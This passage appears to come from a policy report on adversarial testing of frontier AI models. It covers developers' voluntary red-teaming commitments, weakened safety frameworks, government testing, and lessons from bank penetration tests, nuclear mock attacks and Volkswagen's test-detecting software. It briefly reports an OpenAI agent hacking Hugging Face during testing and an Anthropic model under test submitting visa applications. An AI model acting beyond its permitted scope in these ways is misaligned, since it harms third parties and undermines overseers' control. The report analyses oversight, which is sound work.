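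The published results look suspiciously good. Audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination under a common rule of thumb in American employment law. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer in the city took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

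Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a bad result is not a violation. But a published bad result can help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawyer may reasonably advise a client that not publishing is cheaper. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

The expected fine was far smaller than the maximum because the city seldom noticed problems. The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls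 never reached the right department. If officials catch one violation in 17, even the maximum annual fine has an expected cost of only about $32,000. The true detection rate is probably lower, since the 32 audits did not cover employers that published nothing.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that New York City's law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Defenders of discretion could fairly blame bad drafting and a weak enforcer, and the city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act also lets providers judge whether they are exempt. Those that claim an exemption have to register, so officials can at least find them, whereas New York has no such register.

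### Reasons to rate risk honestly

Companies also have reasons to be careful, and some go further than the rules require. In New York, one employer published an audit even though it insisted the rules didn't cover its tool. Another stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. A cautious company may comply with a rule that doesn't apply to it, to avoid an argument or look better than its competitors.

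AI developers have sometimes rated their own models as dangerous when a lower rating would have been easier to justify commercially. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping users with weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release. These decisions suggest that developers don't always play down danger. They are weaker evidence that developers' ratings are generally accurate, because outsiders hear about the alarming ratings but have little means of spotting a reassuring one that was wrong. A warning can also serve as advertising, because customers can take it as a sign that the model is powerful.

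Reputation and liability raise the share of the harm that a company bears. They should work best on the largest developers, which have valuable brands and enough money to pay large damages. A developer with assets of $100 billion that expected to pay for even a quarter of a $10 billion disaster would run Aldermoor's test willingly if no rival was close behind. The leading companies already spend heavily on testing, which is consistent with this. The effect is weaker for a poorer company, for a harm that exceeds even a rich company's assets, and for a harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. If someone uses several chatbots to plan an attack, a court may never establish which of them made the difference.

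Insurance encourages enough testing only if the law makes a company insure against much more of the harm than it could pay for on its own. An insurer that covered only Aldermoor's $500 million share could demand tests or charge more without them. But it would have no more at stake than the company had before, so a $20 million test would still not be worth paying for. If the insurer did not adjust its price to the company's testing, Aldermoor would have even less reason to look for the flaw.

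Pressure from employees may matter more at AI companies than elsewhere, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily leave. But Boeing went ahead even though its staff raised the right concerns. Managers may not act on employees' warnings unless the employees can also safely tell someone outside the company.

### Where under-assessment is most likely

Organisations seem most likely to underrate their risks when a low rating saves them a lot of money, they have discretion over the method, and outsiders cannot easily check the result. All three were true of the German banks' estimates, and the banks underestimated more when the saving or the discretion was greater. Large potential harm to outsiders makes the problem worse, as does a competitor close behind. Having an independent figure to compare with the company's own seems to reduce the problem considerably.

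Frontier developers' assessments of catastrophic misuse meet most of these conditions. A high rating can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release while competitors push ahead, the methods are unsettled, and the victims would mostly be strangers. The assessments are also harder to check than banks' estimates. Even though thousands of borrowers default every year, the bias in German banks' estimates lasted at least until 2012, when the data end. A developer that wrongly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 could go many years without an event that exposed the error.

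Developers have much less reason to underrate everyday faults. If a model writes buggy code or gives rude answers, customers notice, complain and leave, so the developer suffers most of the harm and quickly learns that it was wrong. An official test for such faults would therefore add little.

In response to the evidence, bank regulators kept the banks' own models but set a minimum for the estimated chance of default, and later limited how far a bank's models could reduce its capital below the standard requirement. The equivalent for AI would be to require every frontier developer to run a small set of tests for the gravest harms, however safe it thought its model was, and to leave the rest of the testing to its own judgment. Regulators could also use Plosser and Santos's method as a cheap check. If a developer's own team repeatedly reports less danger than a second team that assesses the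 same model separately, a regulator has good reason to look more closely, even though nobody knows the true risk.

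## Have developers kept their voluntary testing promises?

A company that underrates its own risks may still test its models if it has promised to, and the leading AI developers have publicly made several such promises since 2023. If they reliably keep these promises, a legal duty to test would change little. The promises are easy to find, but it is harder to find out what the companies then did, because for most of this period nobody had the job of checking.

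### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team new models, internally and with independent experts, for every major public release in scope. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects: chemical, biological and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do when connected to other systems and tools; whether it can copy itself; and harms to society such as discrimination.

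The July version of the promise covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not commit a company to testing a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version set a number of hours for red teaming or explained how much would be enough.

The White House also set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them about red teaming, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company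 earned a point only if its own documents, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what it promised.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On red teaming the average was only 35%.

| What the companies had promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| To red-team models internally | 7 |
| To bring in outside red teamers | 8 |
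| To cover all five subjects | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| To share risk information privately with governments | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| To report what their models can do | 16 |

All 16 companies kept the promise in the last row. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a report on a model's abilities also helps to sell it. Six companies, including Inflection, one of the original seven, earned no points for red teaming.

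A company that missed a point may still have tested its models without publishing anything. Companies have a good excuse for keeping quiet about security, where disclosure could help a thief, but a weaker one for red teaming, because they had also promised to report publicly on their adversarial testing. Some of the low scorers may have had little to test, and Wang and colleagues accept that parts of the commitments made little sense for certain companies.

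The points that companies did earn also do not show that testing was thorough, because none of the three indicators measures how hard the testers tried. Two days of casual prompting and 300 hours of expert attacks could both have counted as external red teaming.

A less formal check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä had similar results. On the first anniversary of the commitments, she asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red teaming and of work on watermarks, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the leading developers did adversarial testing in 2023 and 2024, and that many of the other signatories either did not or did not disclose it.

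### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They included several of the White House signatories and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework more easily than whether it has done the red-teaming it promised.

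Twelve companies had published a safety framework when SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed them. Six others had promised one but not produced it: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and deals with risks, and who is in charge. One criterion was whether the company had defined the maximum risk it would accept.

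The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. These figures look worse than they are because full marks would require practices that other industries took decades to develop, so it is more useful to compare the companies with each other. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without developing new practices.

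Several of the weakest areas concern testing. Red teaming is valuable partly because testers can find dangers that nobody had listed, yet none of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Nine scored zero on this and the other three scored at most 10%. No company scored above 10% on using red-teaming results to update its account of how harm might happen. Outsiders had little influence over how companies designed their evaluations, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let external evaluators write their reports without interference.

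The frameworks did better at explaining how the company decides whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But many of the promises to pause were hedged with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to show that a company broke its word.

Stelling and colleagues graded the documents, not the companies' conduct, and this affects the rankings. They placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators and covers much more than the frameworks, puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. A company can evidently do well on written promises and badly on conduct, or the reverse. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company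 that came third in Stelling and colleagues' ranking.

### Companies that changed their promises

A company can weaken or drop a voluntary testing promise whenever it chooses. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking evaluations. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released the model without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and risks, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The final framework, published in August, dropped the thresholds and said only that xAI "may" give qualified red teams unredacted copies of its publications.

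Google DeepMind made smaller changes in the same direction. The second version of its framework said that the company would use red teaming to update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough. The third version says that it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. It also lets the company justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that competitors' models already create. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They say that some may reflect lessons learned, or may have altered only the public document and not the company's internal practices.

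Anthropic made the most important change. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the third version, released in February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation of why it thought the change was right.

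Under the previous version, Anthropic might already lower the safeguards it required of itself if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the reasoning that its own models would then add little risk. This is a reasonable argument for a single company in a race, but any of the leading companies could make it, and if they all did, none of them would stop. The removed commitments covered what would happen after a bad result. Such promises are the hardest to keep because they can delay a product for months.

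Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify such changes. That rule would have made xAI and Google DeepMind explain their changes but would not have blocked them.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before one of its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, internal emails showed executives asking for faster model testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. A class action filed in San Francisco alleges that the hack broke California's law on computer access and fraud. These complaints concern how safely OpenAI ran its tests, and they do not settle whether it followed its published framework. They suggest, however, that pressure to finish testing quickly can cause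 harm, even at a company that scored well for red teaming.

### Testing by the American government

Some developers have agreements under which an outsider, the US government's testing centre CAISI, does the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first of these in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and the Trump administration later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

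NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is substantial access for companies to give when no law requires it.

NIST did not name the models or publish the testers' findings, so the figure of 40 evaluations shows how active the centre is but little about how good the tests were. It also does not show how many were adversarial. The best public evidence for the value of voluntary access is still OpenAI's account of American and British government testers finding serious faults in its products that its own staff had missed.

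These agreements depend on the company's consent, and NIST says one purpose is "driving voluntary product improvements". A developer that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway, and could presumably decline to take part next time.

### The withholding of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it publicly. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic shared the model with selected partners under Project Glasswing, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced restricted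 access through Amazon's cloud service the same day. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

This is probably the strongest evidence for voluntary restraint. Anthropic tested its model, found a danger that mostly threatened other people, told them about it and gave up sales in the meantime, none of which American law required.

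Anthropic also decided for itself when the danger had passed. On 9 June it put a successor, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, according to mythos.one, a website about these models. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking and biology to an older, weaker model, while Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, stayed restricted. The nine-week wait may have given the partners enough time to patch the most important software, but Anthropic did not need anyone else to agree. A less cautious company with the same model could have released it in April.

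### The June executive order

The Mythos episode pushed the White House towards a more formal arrangement. President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. He signed the order on 2 June.

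Accounts differ on how much the text changed. Mitchell calls the May version broader, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical. A shortened time limit may explain the disagreement. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft apparently gave the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order allows 30, so most of the wording could have stayed the same even though the limit that mattered most to developers fell by two thirds.

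The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

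Some news reports described a review before public release, but the order gives the government access before even a limited release. If the framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had chosen to use it, officials would have received Mythos before the Glasswing partners did, and would have had some warning of an ability that took them by surprise.

The order is otherwise undemanding. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government two days and still meet the order's terms. The order sets no consequence for a bad result. It also concentrates on hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside the review.

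According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials finished the framework on time, by early August. AI agents had broken into real companies earlier that summer.

### Whether releases wait for the government

Some observers believe American developers already need the government's permission in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford suggested this when they wrote that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

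The official documents do not support this. The White House order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for new models. CAISI's agreements allow testing before release, but NIST's announcement mentions no power to block a release. Neither document gives an example of a release that waited for clearance. Claude Fable 5 cannot have waited for the review under the order, because it went on sale a week after Trump signed, when officials still had almost eight weeks to design the review. CAISI might have tested it under Anthropic's older agreement.

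Informal pressure could still be strong. A company that sells to the government, or fears a stricter law, may hold a model back until officials seem satisfied, and neither side has much reason to announce it. To check, an outsider would need to know when the government received each model, when the testers finished and when the company had planned to release it. The order does not require anyone to publish these dates, and until someone does, the claim that releases now wait for the government is plausible but unproven.

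If companies do wait because they fear the consequences of refusing, some of the testing in the American record that looks voluntary is really compulsory, with no published rules or right of appeal.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the White House commitments in 2023, did not sign.

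Each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. The accord says that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

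Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Developers share an interest in avoiding regulation and cannot inspect one another's models, though rivalry gives them some reason to expose one another's failures. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public, and that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risk.

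The accord is mainly about auditing. An auditor could check the controls by attacking a model, but none of the reported terms requires this. Aldermoor, the hypothetical developer that relied on a biology benchmark, could sign the accord, appoint an auditor and set up a board committee without asking a biologist to attack its safeguards.

The government soon began putting more pressure on the signatories. Trump had appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the accord. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*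 (Stan, 2026).

The accord set no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of its board committee.

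These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can see whether a company has announced an auditor by New Year. They are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also awkward, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards the auditors are supposed to check. The companies will also write those standards themselves.

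### What would have happened without the promises

Voluntary testing has found serious faults that developers then fixed, but it has been uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming on every subject they had promised to cover, while six other signatories could show none. A legal duty would therefore have added the least testing at the companies people worry about most often. It would also have made it harder for the leading companies to weaken their commitments later, as three of them did.

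Whether the promises caused any of the testing is much less certain. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, a year before the White House asked for it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. That could mean membership helps, or only that large companies with many safety staff join such bodies.

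To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what similar companies did without a promise. Seven companies showed evidence of internal red teaming. Their scores would be the same whether the White House commitment led all seven to do it or they would all have done it anyway, because Wang and colleagues measured each company once, at the end of 2024, and scored no company that had not signed.

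Companies outside the agreements make a poor comparison group for judging whether signing matters. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, but they also work under a different government and face different customers, which could explain why they published none. Six companies signed in Seoul and published no framework, so signing is not enough to ensure publication.

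Outsiders also see a selective sample of test results. Most come from companies that chose to describe a test, usually after fixing the fault it found. Companies have little reason to publicise a weak test or a fault they decided not to fix. It is also impossible to say how many dangerous releases voluntary testing has prevented, because there is no comparison group and no public record of releases that never happened.

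Newer evidence will be harder to interpret because a company that tests a model today may be keeping a promise, obeying a law or doing both. The EU has required adversarial testing for the riskiest models since August 2025, and California has penalised developers for breaking their own frameworks since January 2026. The thresholds in these laws may offer the best comparison. Researchers could use Wang and colleagues' indicators to score companies just above and just below California's $500 million revenue line, before and after the law took effect. So few companies train frontier models that even this would give only a rough answer.

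## What compulsory adversarial tests have achieved in other industries

The duties that the EU and California impose on AI developers are too recent to show what compulsion achieves, but finance and nuclear power have a longer record. Since 2014 British regulators have used hired attackers to break into banks' computer systems, and since 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has staged mock armed raids on them. Manufacturers can cheat on a test they all know in advance, as Volkswagen did for years on a car emissions test.

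### From voluntary to compulsory tests in finance

Britain's scheme, CBEST, is somewhere between voluntary and compulsory. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that the financial regulators regularly agree on a list of firms to test. They may also ask for a test after a security incident, and firms can volunteer. The letter to a chosen firm "requests" a test, but few banks would want to refuse their regulator.

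The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and let national authorities decide whether to adopt it. It was modelled on CBEST and led to more than 100 tests over the next six years, according to the unsigned website doratlpt.pages.dev. In February 2025, authorities were still only "encouraged" to use it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025).

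The EU made adversarial tests compulsory for some financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which was adopted in December 2022 and has applied since January 2025. Every financial firm except the very smallest must have a testing programme, test the systems behind its critical functions at least once a year, and fix the problems it finds, but it chooses those tests according to its own risks. Selected firms must also undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, in which testers imitate the criminals or spies most likely to attack that firm. Regulators can change the interval for a particular firm.

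A public authority decides which firms must be tested. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, lists systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, clearing houses, and the largest stock exchanges and insurers. The authority must require a test from each listed firm unless the firm's risk and importance do not justify one, and it can add firms that are not on the list. The ECB is the authority for the biggest banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

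The biggest banks must always hire external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire outsiders for every third test. A firm that tests every three years could therefore go nine years between tests by outsiders, which is a weak guarantee of independence. All firms must always use an outside company to study the threats.

### From threat intelligence to repair plan

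A European test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm appoints a small control team to manage the test and keep it secret from everyone else. Even the staff who defend the network are not told, because they would be more alert than usual if they expected an attack. Within six months the firm proposes which critical functions to attack, and the authority decides whether the proposal is good enough.

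An intelligence company then spends about four weeks working out who might attack the firm and what an attacker could learn about it. It proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. One may be speculative, so the test can include a threat that nobody has yet seen.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on the live systems that the firm and its customers depend on. Testers may research employees, trick one into giving up a password, and move from machine to machine towards targets agreed beforehand. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that a strong outer defence doesn't leave the systems behind it untested. AI developers do much the same when they give testers a model with some safeguards turned off.

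Because attacking live systems is risky, the rules require testers to have insurance, remove any malicious software they planted and securely delete the passwords they stole. The control team can suspend the test if it threatens to disrupt the firm or its customers.

Afterwards the testers and the defenders each write a report, and they replay the attack together. The firm sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. The plan must state the cause of each weakness, the proposed remedy, who is responsible and when the work should finish. The authority then certifies that the test followed the rules, but not that the firm is secure.

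CBEST works similarly, although the regulator picks the business services to attack and the Bank of England accredits the testers. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* says that CBEST takes 9 to 12 months on average and is "not a pass/fail test". Testers must say what they could have achieved with more time, since real attackers have no deadline. Supervisors then monitor the repairs for a further 6 to 12 months, or longer.

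Much of the European rulebook came from experience with the voluntary scheme. The European Commission cites that experience as a reason for the 12-week minimum and for its advice to assign at least two officials to each test. It also strongly encourages authorities not to let those officials supervise the same firm during the test, partly so that the firm treats the test as a chance to learn. Schuett and colleagues recommended that AI regulators likewise watch what companies do before writing detailed rules.

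### What the attackers found in banks

The attackers usually get far. In 13 British tests covered by the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had not installed security updates, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities. Poor monitoring let attackers go unnoticed in the early stages.

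Firms in the same tests rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because a bank can follow hacker groups closely and still store passwords insecurely. But a supervisor would have learned little about the spreadsheets from the high ratings.

A year-long simulated attack can show a supervisor what it needs to know, which is how far an attacker could get by combining these faults. A cheap scan would have found some of the faults, such as an unpatched computer, but it would not have shown this. The security holes in ChatGPT Agent also looked harmless until testers combined them.

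It is harder to say whether the tests make banks safer over time. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic precautions, and the 2025 findings were still about them. Firms may be fixing individual faults without addressing the causes, which the Bank warns against, or each year's firms may be new to the exercise. The reports are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell which. There is strong evidence that the tests find serious faults but much weaker evidence that they prevent attacks, because neither report compares real break-ins at tested and untested firms.

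Finance also provides little evidence yet about the effect of making tests compulsory. The detailed European rules appeared in June 2025, and a test that used all the time allowed would take roughly 60 weeks from notification to repair plan, so few compulsory tests can have finished. For now, the law's main achievement is wider coverage, since a large bank in a country that never adopted TIBER-EU can no longer go untested.

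### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American law requires a mock attack at each nuclear power plant at least every three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how one works. Inspectors first study the site and play through attacks on a model of it. With help from serving members of the US special forces, they then write scenarios aimed at the weak points they found. A mock adversary force carries out the scenarios at the plant, usually in two exercises, with electronic equipment in place of live weapons.

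The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC gives each exercise one of four scores:

- effective, if the guards carry out the approved defence plan successfully;
- marginal, if they save the target set as a whole but the attackers reach part of it;
- ineffective, if they fail to carry out the plan effectively;
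- indeterminate, if something went so wrong with the exercise that nobody can judge the outcome.

The NRC's 18 inspections in 2025, one of which was at a fuel plant, included 33 exercises. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective, a failure rate of 6%. In 2014 the rate was 4%, with one failure in 23 exercises, according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

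The plants did much worse before the attacks of 11 September 2001, with close to half of those tested in the 1990s programme showing significant weaknesses. The NRC later assumed a more dangerous attacker and shortened the interval between tests from about eight years to three, so the fall in failures probably reflects a real improvement. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because the older one counts plants, each of which faced several mock attacks, and the recent ones count individual exercises.

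The plants also knew that the mock attackers were coming. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, complained that plants had added guards and barriers before the exercises, and that the mock terrorists had neither the training nor the weapons of real ones. Later reforms dealt with much of this, but a complete surprise is hardly possible, because it takes advance planning to provide one guard force to fight the mock attackers and another to protect the site from real ones. A good score therefore shows that the defence can work when the guards are ready, but is weaker evidence that it would work on an ordinary night.

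A plant that does badly in a mock attack faces mild consequences. It must put temporary protection in place where needed and correct the fault, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then rates how serious the failure was. Every failed exercise since 2018 has been rated "green", the least serious of four ratings, which brings no further action once the plant has fixed the problem. Ordinary inspections found most of the 61 security faults identified at power plants in 2025. Cybersecurity inspections found 41, compared with five from mock attacks.

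The government is now handing these exercises over to the industry. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028, after which each plant will run its own and the NRC will observe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says that the agency's security inspections will keep their basic goals at about half the previous cost, and cites 25 years of experience.

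The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that has followed the programme for years, thinks oversight is becoming as lax as it was before the 2001 attacks. The group recalls in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the old programme of mock attacks had already been in disarray for three years when al-Qaeda struck. It objects to a rule proposed in June 2026, which it says would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences.

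The NRC can argue from the low failure rates that nuclear plants have learned to defend themselves and need less supervision. But the plants may have learned because somebody else designed the attacks, and a plant that writes its own scenario has an obvious reason to avoid its weakest point. The NRC has until June 2028 to plan the change to plant-written scenarios, and how it checks them will probably matter more than how many inspectors it sends to watch.

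### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Emissions tests, though not adversarial, show what can happen when the law fixes every detail of a test. Before 2015 a regulator or manufacturer measured a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. This made the results easy to compare, but it also made the test easy to recognise.

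Volkswagen's diesel software monitored steering, speed, air pressure and engine running time. When these matched the conditions of an official emissions test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal American limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen fitted such software to about 11 million cars worldwide.

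The official test did not expose Volkswagen's fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, used portable equipment to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, polluted far more than the law allowed. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions had caused the results, and offered a software update that did not fix the excess emissions. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

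The approval test had failed, but the power to withhold approval still let the regulators force an answer once outsiders had supplied the evidence.

Within days of announcing the violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, without saying what they would be. The EU, which had been working on a road test before the scandal, required one for new models from September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

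Regulators kept the laboratory test, which is still the best way to compare car models, but they added less predictable measurements and stopped relying on a single check before sale. However, the European road test has published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so manufacturers know roughly what to expect.

### What the useful tests had in common

The three kinds of test differ on several points that a law on AI would also have to settle.

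| | Bank tests under DORA | Nuclear mock attacks led by the NRC | US car emissions tests before 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Firms chosen by the authority | Every plant | Every new model |
| Who chooses the attack or test | An outside company proposes, the firm selects and the authority approves | NRC inspectors | The regulator, in published rules |
| Do the defenders know? | Only a small control team | Yes | Yes |
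| Where it happens | On live systems | At the plant, with simulated weapons | In a laboratory |
| What follows a bad result | A repair plan that goes to the authority | Correction, and further action if the fault is serious | No approval for sale |

In finance and nuclear power, a public authority decides who must undergo testing, so a bank is tested even if it considers itself secure. But employers in New York City could decide for themselves whether the city's law on hiring tools covered them.

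The attacks also vary. A bank's testers build their scenarios around that bank and can change tactics halfway through, and the NRC's inspectors target each site's particular weaknesses. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had to fool only one known procedure, and would have found it much harder to write software that recognised every possible journey.

A bad result leads to repairs that an official can follow up. Without that, testers could find 36 ways into a bank and the bank could leave them all open.

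Confidentiality is the most debatable feature. Banks and plants have good reason to hide their weak points from criminals, and secrecy may also lead to more honest testing, because a bank that knew its failures would reach the newspapers might look for gentler testers. But secrecy also means that only officials can judge whether the testing was any good. Outsiders caught Volkswagen because they could buy or borrow a car and measure its emissions themselves. Confidential reports work best when the authority is competent and independent, and when outsiders can still test the product.

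These features tend to appear together, so nobody can say how much each contributes. No one chose at random which banks or plants to test, either. Although the features have not been proven to improve safety, they are sensible starting points for AI.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

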